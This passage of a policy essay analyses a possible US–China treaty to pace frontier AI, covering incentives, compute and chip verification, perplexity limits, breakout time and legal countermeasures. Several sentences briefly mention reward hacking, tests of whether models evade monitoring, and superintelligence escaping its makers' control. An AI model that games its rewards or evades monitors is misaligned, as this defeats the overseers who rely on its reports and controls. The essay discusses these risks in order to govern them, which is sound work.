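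Companies' statements still warrant caution. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower pace. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied to everyone might suit the leading company. That does not make Amodei's concern false, but it is a reason to let someone other than the companies set the pace.

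### The American lead and China's second place

The United States has a narrow lead in the race for the most capable models. American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The lead depends heavily on hardware. Kumari cites a White House figure that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. China is ahead in other areas, including open-source models, the use of AI in government and industry, and power generation, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

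The United States is ahead of China in AI, so it has something to lose from a treaty, and China has reason to question what it would gain. If both countries stopped improving their models tomorrow, China would stay behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

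A state accepts a deal only if it prefers the deal to what happens without one. Washington can make a deal more attractive, for example by letting China draw level under shared limits. It can also make having no deal less attractive by threatening to throttle China's progress, most obviously by restricting its access to advanced chips, where the US has the advantage. But the threat gives Washington bargaining power only if Beijing can avoid the restrictions by agreeing.

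It is also doubtful that Washington could bear the consequences of carrying out the threat. China could respond by restricting exports of the rare earths that American missiles and drones need. Kyle Chan says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington must "tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Beijing has also avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips to develop its own industry. The longer this policy succeeds, the less losing access to American chips will matter to China. So throttling is probably a stronger threat now than it will be later, but using it would speed up China's efforts to do without American suppliers.

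### Would Beijing cheat?

Goldstein and Salib assume that China could be induced to make a deal. Dodge and Hochberg, in an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, think China would then break it, writing that Beijing "intends to cheat". They also argue that arms control appeals to China because a country that is behind gains if it speeds up while everyone else slows down.

They support the charge with the Versailles precedent, Soviet violations during the Cold War, and China's record on trade agreements, which they say it has used to enter foreign markets while protecting its own. They also consider AI nearly impossible to inspect, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They propose instead that the United States deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent as broadly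 as possible, without seeking their cooperation.

Dodge and Hochberg argue convincingly that a promise nobody could check would be worth little in a contest this important, and that past Soviet cheating is a good reason not to rely on goodwill. But they offer no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders intend, and a history of avoiding trade obligations is only limited evidence about a treaty on a technology that might endanger the Chinese state. In the compliance condition, they assume that G is large and positive for Beijing, and they do not consider what happens if Chinese leaders come to fear losing control of AI.

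There are some signs that states might show restraint. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. It already reviews AI systems before deployment to control what they produce, and could adapt that process to safety. China would be doing this for its own purposes, and it is little evidence of whether Beijing would obey limits on training. Still, a government building the means to control its own companies would at least be able to comply with such limits.

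The Versailles example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Dodge and Hochberg draw. By their own account, other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to respond. Detection worked, but S, what a state loses if it is caught, was too low. For AI, they expect detection to fail as well, but their policy of denial would face much the same problem. They describe smuggled Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. To stop this, the United States would have to know where chips are and who is using them, which is much of what treaty inspectors would need to know.

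Their second argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China will refuse second place. A treaty that froze both countries at their present level would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to want it unless it planned to cheat. A treaty that held back only the leader would let China catch up, but the United States would refuse it. China's attitude to "arms control" may therefore depend mostly on which of these treaties is offered.

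### When safety looks like containment

To Beijing, the offers so far look like the first kind. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for global coordination but also for keeping the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook", KPBS reports, and a foreign ministry spokesperson complained of fearmongering. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power that advanced models need.

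The suspicion is older than that essay. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), Mark Beall, an American advocate of a deal, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The remark shows how an American success story about arms control can sound to someone who identifies with the Soviet side, though one remark in a meeting is weak evidence of government policy.

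Chinese officials also have an interest in calling every chip restriction hostile, since they want the chips. An American proposal may come from real fear of AI and still leave China weaker. Beijing has no easy way to test an American's motives, but it can look at what the United States would give up. If the United States offered to limit its own training, under inspections that China could trust, that would be better evidence of good faith than further warnings about the danger.

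### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei gives reasons both to slow AI development and to stay ahead in it. The September essay argues that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, it could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside companies, then coordination among companies and governments in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian states. But Amodei also wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to provide breathing room, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The November sequel calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first.

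These aims are consistent for a leader acting without a treaty. In the Armstrong model, a larger lead lets the leader be safer and still win. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft paper, reaches a similar result when the advantage is large enough. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. To slow down that much without a deal, the United States would first have to widen its lead. In 2026, Anthropic proposed something like this, arguing that stricter action on chip exports and on the copying of American models might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expected such a lead to help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

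The lead over China might just as easily make agreement harder. Keeping China well behind gives Beijing more reason to speed up, and increases the hostility that makes races dangerous in the Armstrong model. Amodei admits a similar problem for companies, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety while racing to superintelligence leads others to race too. The same objection applies to countries, but it is weaker the more China would have raced anyway, which is probably a good deal given how heavily Beijing was already investing.

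Amodei does not expect a broad treaty soon. Kumari reports that the essay describes substantially limiting the overall rate of AI development as much harder than reaching narrower agreements, because the incentive to defect could be "enormous". Any deal would need either strong verification or stakes low enough that a violation would not give the cheater an overwhelming military advantage. This is close to the compliance condition, since strong verification raises p and low stakes keep G small. However, a treaty with such low stakes may do little to stop a race for the systems that could provide that advantage.

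### What one company's delay achieves

Anthropic has tried a small slowdown on its own. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that estimate is probably slightly too low.

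The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can improve algorithms and run experiments while the big run waits, so they later recover some of the lost time. Rivals also keep working. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replies that, besides delaying the run, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The six-week figure may therefore understate what the company is giving up, and perhaps what it achieves.

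Lifland expects more from waiting periods, in which a company must wait some time after building a new model before using it for AI research. The table gives the group's median estimates, with the delay to AI that fully automates AI research in the second column and the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in the third.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
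| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the rapid phase of progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, covering every model improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, and they come from a group that wants an international slowdown. They are also generous in assuming a wait that no law requires. Even so, they illustrate the incentive problem, which is that a company that slows down bears most of the disadvantage while everyone shares the small benefit. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet the world gains perhaps two or three days.

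Lifland's group draws a more drastic conclusion than Amodei. It thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. It recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. A visible American pause could give China the confidence to stop as well if it thinks it is in a stag hunt, but if it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it would use the time to catch up.

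## Could a secret violation be found in time?

If governments let inspectors into their data centres, the inspectors could probably find a large illegal training run there. A small run at a hidden site would be much harder to find, and forbidden research harder still. Detection meets the compliance condition only if it comes early enough for other states to act, so inspections have to be fast as well as accurate.

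Most verification plans focus on AI chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Building a model also takes data and algorithms, but these are easy to copy and hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect controls on chips to stay useful even if the methods of building AI change.

### What would inspectors count?

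The MIRI draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It measures groups of chips in "H100 equivalents", a unit named after one of Nvidia's AI chips.

| What the draft limits | Level | Rule above that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Any training | 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
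| Connected chips | 16 H100 equivalents | Owners must keep them at declared, monitored sites |

An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Training never uses chips at full capacity. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give "around one week" for 10²², which assumes the chips run at their full rated speed.

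Waiting five years would deter a hobbyist, but a government would use more chips to finish sooner. About 325 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen, they would cost about $10 million, which a state could easily afford. It could split them among 21 sites, each within the limit. The draft forbids networking small groups of chips to get around the rule, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

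### Tracing the chips

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, move it to a declared site and hand over a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a government could not report chips as scrap and keep using them.

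Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. They also discuss chips that would report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each reply took would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

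New chips are fairly easy to trace because so few factories can make them. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The United States and China would each suspect the other of holding some back, and smuggling has made the sales records unreliable. Inspectors would have to combine those records with intelligence, electricity data and tips from insiders.

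Satellites can spot a huge data centre and the power lines that feed it, but a small one would be harder to distinguish from other buildings. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so 325 of them would use less than half a megawatt even if cooling and other equipment doubled the total, and plenty of ordinary buildings use that much. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

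### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip at a declared site might be training a forbidden model or running a permitted one (inference). The main proposal for telling these apart is "compute accounting". The site's operator declares all the work its chips have done, inspectors check the declarations, and the operator shows that the undeclared chip-hours are too few to train a forbidden model.

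The accounts would have to be very accurate. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so a banned run of that size would use 0.8% of them, or 0.08% at a site ten times larger. A method with a 5% margin of error could detect a run as large as those the biggest companies carry out, but would easily miss one just over the draft's limit.

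To check the declarations, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work on computers that both governments trust and compare the results. They could also use power meters and network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, to check whether the declared work accounted for all the activity. Nobody has yet built a computer centre that Washington and Beijing both trust, and building one would be a substantial project.

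A cruder method is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Running a chatbot moves little more than text in and out of a group, while training across many groups requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could apply such limits with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. If the 128 chips in their example group were H100s, the group could reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in about seven and a half months, so enforcing the draft's threshold would require smaller groups or additional checks.

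### Why the limits erode

Better algorithms weaken every limit on computation over time because they do the same work with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall in the number needed each year. At that rate, work that takes C operations today will take C/3ᵗ after t years, and a hundredfold fall will take log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. Work that once took 10²⁴ operations would then take 10²², which 16 unmonitored H100s could finish in 18 days.

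The parties could lower the limits to keep up. The head of the draft's technical body could lower them immediately for thirty days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower after that. The largest unmonitored group would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. After two and a half years the parties would have to monitor every H100, and eventually home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

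Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten the five-year run on 16 H100s to about eight months, and inspectors might get no warning.

Figures from 2026 suggest that a fixed limit on training compute can become badly outdated. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A treaty that copied the 10²⁶ reporting threshold from a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, would have missed these models. The MIRI draft's limit is a hundred times lower and would probably have caught them, but it would also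 ban much weaker models.

### Restricting research

Because limits on chips become less effective over time, the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check that every training run above 10²² operations used only methods on an approved list. A new and unusually efficient method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

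This is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. Researchers can develop an idea on paper and test it in runs below 10²² operations, which need no approval. A government accused of hiding such work would have to prove that it was not happening, and letting inspectors count what was inside a building would not prove that.

So inspectors would have to rely mostly on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Interviews might reveal inconsistent stories, and a whistleblower might expose a whole project. Baker and colleagues consider both methods simple and well established, but uncertain to work, because success depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Anyone who exposed a state's secret project to foreign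 inspectors would also take a serious personal risk, especially in China.

AI may weaken these methods. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) states that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. The more research AI does, the fewer people need to know about a secret project, which leaves fewer to interview. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government set on cheating could also train the refusal out of its own models.

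### How much time would there be?

Breakout time is how long a forbidden project takes to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. The shorter it is, the better inspections need to be. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden project. If the project takes twelve months, they have a 72% chance of finding it before it finishes. If algorithms became three times as efficient over the next year, a project using the same chips would then take only four months, and the same inspectors would have a 34% chance of finding it in time.

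Other states also need time to respond. If they took two months to agree on what to do, they would have to discover the violation in the first two of the four months, and the chance of that is 19%. If a state would gain as much from cheating successfully as it would lose if caught, the chance of catching it in time must be at least 50% to deter it.

A government could also cheat openly. If it expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and a limit of 10²⁶ in about a month. These times don't predict when a dangerous system would appear, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. They do show that declaring chips does little to lengthen breakout time and mainly lets other states see the breakout begin.

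Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that if the parties dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough, but with breakout this fast, a lot depends on that will.

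### What is ready now?

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually be enough by itself. They are security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The table combines these with the methods from the other studies.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
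| Inspections and cameras at declared sites | How many chips are there | Usable now, with access |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites, false declarations, forbidden research | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Satellite images | Large building projects and power supplies | Usable now, as a supplement |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Little by itself, but it obstructs large training runs | Minor changes to existing technology |
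| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips did the work declared | In trials; needs research |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Needs research and perhaps new chips |

The three main studies reach different conclusions about how soon states could verify agreements. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because giving inspectors generous access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably evade chip-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

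Most of this disagreement is about what governments would tolerate. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and therefore inspectors with wide access. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of chips for secret work, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that developers can train large models across many small sites. Their assumptions seem to fit current relations between the United States and China better.

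The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI draft, the study with Thiergart, and the Oxford report. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and the study by Baker and colleagues. The studies also don't all cover violations as small as those the draft would ban. Baker and colleagues studied the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's limit. Their findings are encouraging about detecting a major company's training run, but provide much less evidence about whether 325 chips in a warehouse would be detected.

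By 2026 some of the tools had reached trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of their work as a check. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its verification equipment on racks of H100 servers, and the team will publish the failures too. Amodo builds these tools and has an interest in the field's success. A few racks are far from a national system that has to withstand a hostile government, but publishing the failures should help show how large the gap is.

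### Inspections that reveal too much

A government may refuse inspections thorough enough to detect a violation. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even if both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

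An AI treaty would expose secrets, including the location of a country's most valuable computers, which a rival could learn from the register of chips. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips in known places, because other states could disable them more easily. But a government that feared an attack would see the register as a list of targets.

Inspections could also expose training methods. Before approving a training run above 10²² operations, the draft's technical staff could examine all the run's code and data. They would need permission to copy the data, but they could remember a good idea. Learning a method that cut the computation needed to a third would be worth about a year of progress, which could erase the whole American lead as Amodei estimates it. American companies probably have more to lose from such a leak, although China would worry about inspectors near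 its military systems.

Harack and colleagues propose to address this with special hardware in each data centre and a separate, jointly verified centre that could check the work without revealing its contents. Inspectors would learn that a run was within the limit, for example, but not how the model worked. This would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, but each side would need to be sure that the equipment could neither leak its secrets nor accept false data from the other side. The two governments would have to examine the design and manufacture together, which is one reason Harack and colleagues expect their plan to take years.

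### Is verification impossible?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, claims that nobody could verify compliance with an AI agreement. Verification researchers reply that the technical problems look solvable. Others, including Panda and Daley, draw on nuclear history to answer him.

That history does show that verification can improve when governments work on it. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made more agreements realistic and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Amodo points to Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and to a joint US-Soviet experiment with verification methods. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

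The comparison is limited because a missile does roughly the same damage from one year to the next, while a given number of chips can do more each year as algorithms improve. If verification takes five years to develop and the threefold annual trend continues, work that takes 10²⁴ operations today will by then take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft requires a report. The verification tools could therefore be ready on schedule but too late for the limits they were built to check.

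Sacks is therefore mostly right that agreements "cannot be verified" at present, at least for rules on what chips may compute, but the phrase is too strong as a claim about what is possible. Inspectors can already count chips at known sites. Deterrence requires near-certain detection only if a government expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance.

### Limiting what models can do instead

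In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies limit AI by how well models predict text, a measure known as perplexity. A treaty could use the same measure. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity, or "loss", is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

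GPT-3.5 had a perplexity score of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 had a score of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they can monitor AI better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

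A treaty limit on loss would have an advantage over a limit on computation, because it would not weaken as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm let a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a third of the computation, a limit set at 0.70 would still apply. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, said that perplexity seemed a better measure for pacing than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently.

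Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it covers only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

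| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

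Kaplan adds that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended, so the limit might make models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use their time at the limit to find better ways to train models.

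OpenAI had already conceded some of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which acknowledges that the measure leaves out advances after pretraining, that companies use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement in loss could mean a large jump in ability, so negotiators would struggle to decide how far apart to set successive limits.

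The MIRI draft avoids Kaplan's main objection because it counts the operations used in reinforcement learning as training. But it leaves out the operations a finished model uses when it reasons for longer about a problem, and this gap is growing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to longer reasoning to improve results.

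Perplexity would also be hard for rival states to verify. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, which it would be unlikely to give to Chinese inspectors, but a public test would let developers train on the answers. A cheating government would want its model to look weaker than it was, and could submit an inferior one for testing. Inspectors would have to confirm that they had the real model, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this against a well-resourced state.

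Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, checks on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside companies. These track the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but each requires more access to the developer's secrets. A company might grant that access to auditors from its own country, but between the United States and China, counting chips and operations is probably still the most practical place to start, with limits low enough to account for several years of improvement in algorithms.

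## What can be done to a state that breaks the rules?

Short of using force, other states can damage a violator's reputation, stop keeping their own promises to it, cut off its trade and technology, or ask the UN Security Council to act. Each of these has sometimes worked against weaker states, but they have rarely stopped a great power quickly, and an AGI treaty would mostly have to restrain two great powers.

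How large a penalty has to be depends partly on how well inspections work. Rearranging the compliance condition gives

S ≥ G(1 − p)/p,

where S is the loss if caught, G the gain from cheating and p the chance of being caught in time. With a 72% chance of catching a hidden project in time, a penalty worth about 0.4 times the gain is enough to deter it. At 34%, the chance after a year of better algorithms, the penalty has to be about twice the gain. If other states also take two months to agree on a response, the chance falls to 19%, and the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. States that decide slowly therefore need much harsher penalties.

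| Response | Who decides | Cost to the states responding | Against a great power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public accusation | Any government | Small, unless it reveals intelligence sources | Weak by itself |
| Suspending the same promises | Each injured party | The restraint the treaty was meant to secure | Always available, but may restart the race |
| Exclusion from chips and other benefits | Governments that control the supply | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Slow if the target makes its own |
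| Countermeasures | Each injured state, at its own legal risk | Lost trade, and liability if it was wrong | Lawful, but the target can hit back |
| Economic sanctions | Governments, alone or in groups | Lost trade | Expensive and seldom decisive |
| Security Council measures | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Shared among all UN members | Impossible if the target has a veto |

### Reputation, reciprocity and exclusion

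A government that breaks a treaty may find others less willing to sign the next one. This penalty places little burden on the other states, but it matters only to a government that still wants agreements. A government that expected AGI to give it permanent dominance might not care.

Reputation alone also seems to do little to make states keep an agreement. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Both eleven months and four years after the code's adoption, most of the people consulted in four high-income countries reported no significant policy changes as a direct result of it. But few voters follow the recruitment of nurses, and a broken AGI treaty would attract far more attention.

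Political pressure has occasionally persuaded a great power to comply with a treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States later said it would conclude no new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The pressure worked partly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted further agreements, and even then it took six years. The unfinished radar posed little danger during that time, but a state could finish a forbidden AI system and copy it within months.

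Suspending the same promises is faster. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could train one too, subject to conditions under treaty law. Such reciprocity works fairly well in trade. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions, so each has something to withhold from a member that cheats. Disarmament differs because all states have an interest in each one keeping its promise, so disarmament treaties rely on independent inspection.

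Whether reciprocity would punish China depends on which game the two states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would punish China by taking away the benefit of American restraint. But if the main danger is that superintelligence escapes its makers' control, an American project would add a second source of the same danger. The threat might still deter a violation, but carrying it out would be hard to defend as a way of saving the agreement.

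Excluding a state from benefits avoids that problem. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could also stop outsiders from renting chips through the cloud or using AI models remotely. This would be a serious threat to most countries because the chip supply chain depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

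China is building its own supply chain, however, and both great powers already own many chips. Chips usually last a few years, so a state that lost its suppliers would weaken gradually. The United States also has less to threaten China with because it has already denied China many of its best chips, and a penalty that a state already suffers for other reasons does not deter it from cheating.

Exclusion can work without a treaty, as it does in finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering. These are not legally binding, but banks become wary of countries that the FATF blacklists, which have included Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it. Exclusion seems to work best on countries that the excluding group can easily do without.

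### Countermeasures

Some penalties would be illegal if the state being penalized had not broken the rules first. For example, a separate treaty might require the United States to leave China's assets alone. A countermeasure is a temporary refusal to perform such a duty, without using force, to make a violator comply. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts often rely on them.

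An unfriendly but lawful act needs no such justification. The Commission calls this "retorsion", and its examples include embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. If the United States owes China no duty to supply a certain chip, it can stop selling that chip whether or not China has cheated, though trade agreements may create such a duty.

If the United States concluded that China had carried out a forbidden training run, it would have to call on China to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures. It could first take urgent steps to protect its rights, such as temporarily freezing assets that China might otherwise withdraw. It would have to direct its countermeasures at China alone, choose reversible ones as far as possible, and end them once China had complied.

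Countermeasures must aim to obtain compliance, which includes repairing the damage, and not to punish. Including repair matters for AI because the violation may be over by the time anyone discovers it. The Commission allows countermeasures against a state that has stopped breaking the law but refuses to make reparation, so injured states could arguably continue them until China destroyed the forbidden model. However, they would have trouble confirming that no copy remained.

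Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking account of how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake. Tribunals have applied this requirement both loosely and strictly. The Commission discusses a loose application from 1978, in a dispute that began when France stopped an American airline from changing to a different size of aircraft in London on its way from the West Coast. The United States responded by moving to stop all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitral tribunal found this response permissible, although it was rather more severe economically than the French action, because important principles of air transport policy were also at stake.

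The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997. Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

It is hard to say what response would be proportionate to a forbidden training run. The run might have harmed nobody yet, which suggests a mild response. But the rule would protect people against a possible catastrophe, and the Commission counts the importance of the protected interest when judging proportionality. This probably permits severe economic measures, but not everything that rival states might want to do.

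A state that takes countermeasures also does so at its own risk. If the United States acted on wrong intelligence and China had trained nothing, the United States would have broken the law, even if its mistake was honest, and China could take countermeasures in return. This is a strong reason to want a trusted inspection before acting.

Other parties to the treaty could probably act too. Under the Commission's articles, every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, and the usual example is a breach of a disarmament treaty. A state outside the treaty would have a weaker legal case. The Commission describes the practice of countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured as "limited and rather embryonic" and leaves open whether they may take them.

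No countermeasure may involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights. The Commission also says that states must follow any dispute procedure they have agreed to. Countermeasures must stop if the violation has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. A political body does not count as a court, and the Executive Council in the MIRI draft is unlikely to count either, because the accused state might be one of its two members.

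### Sanctions and the Security Council

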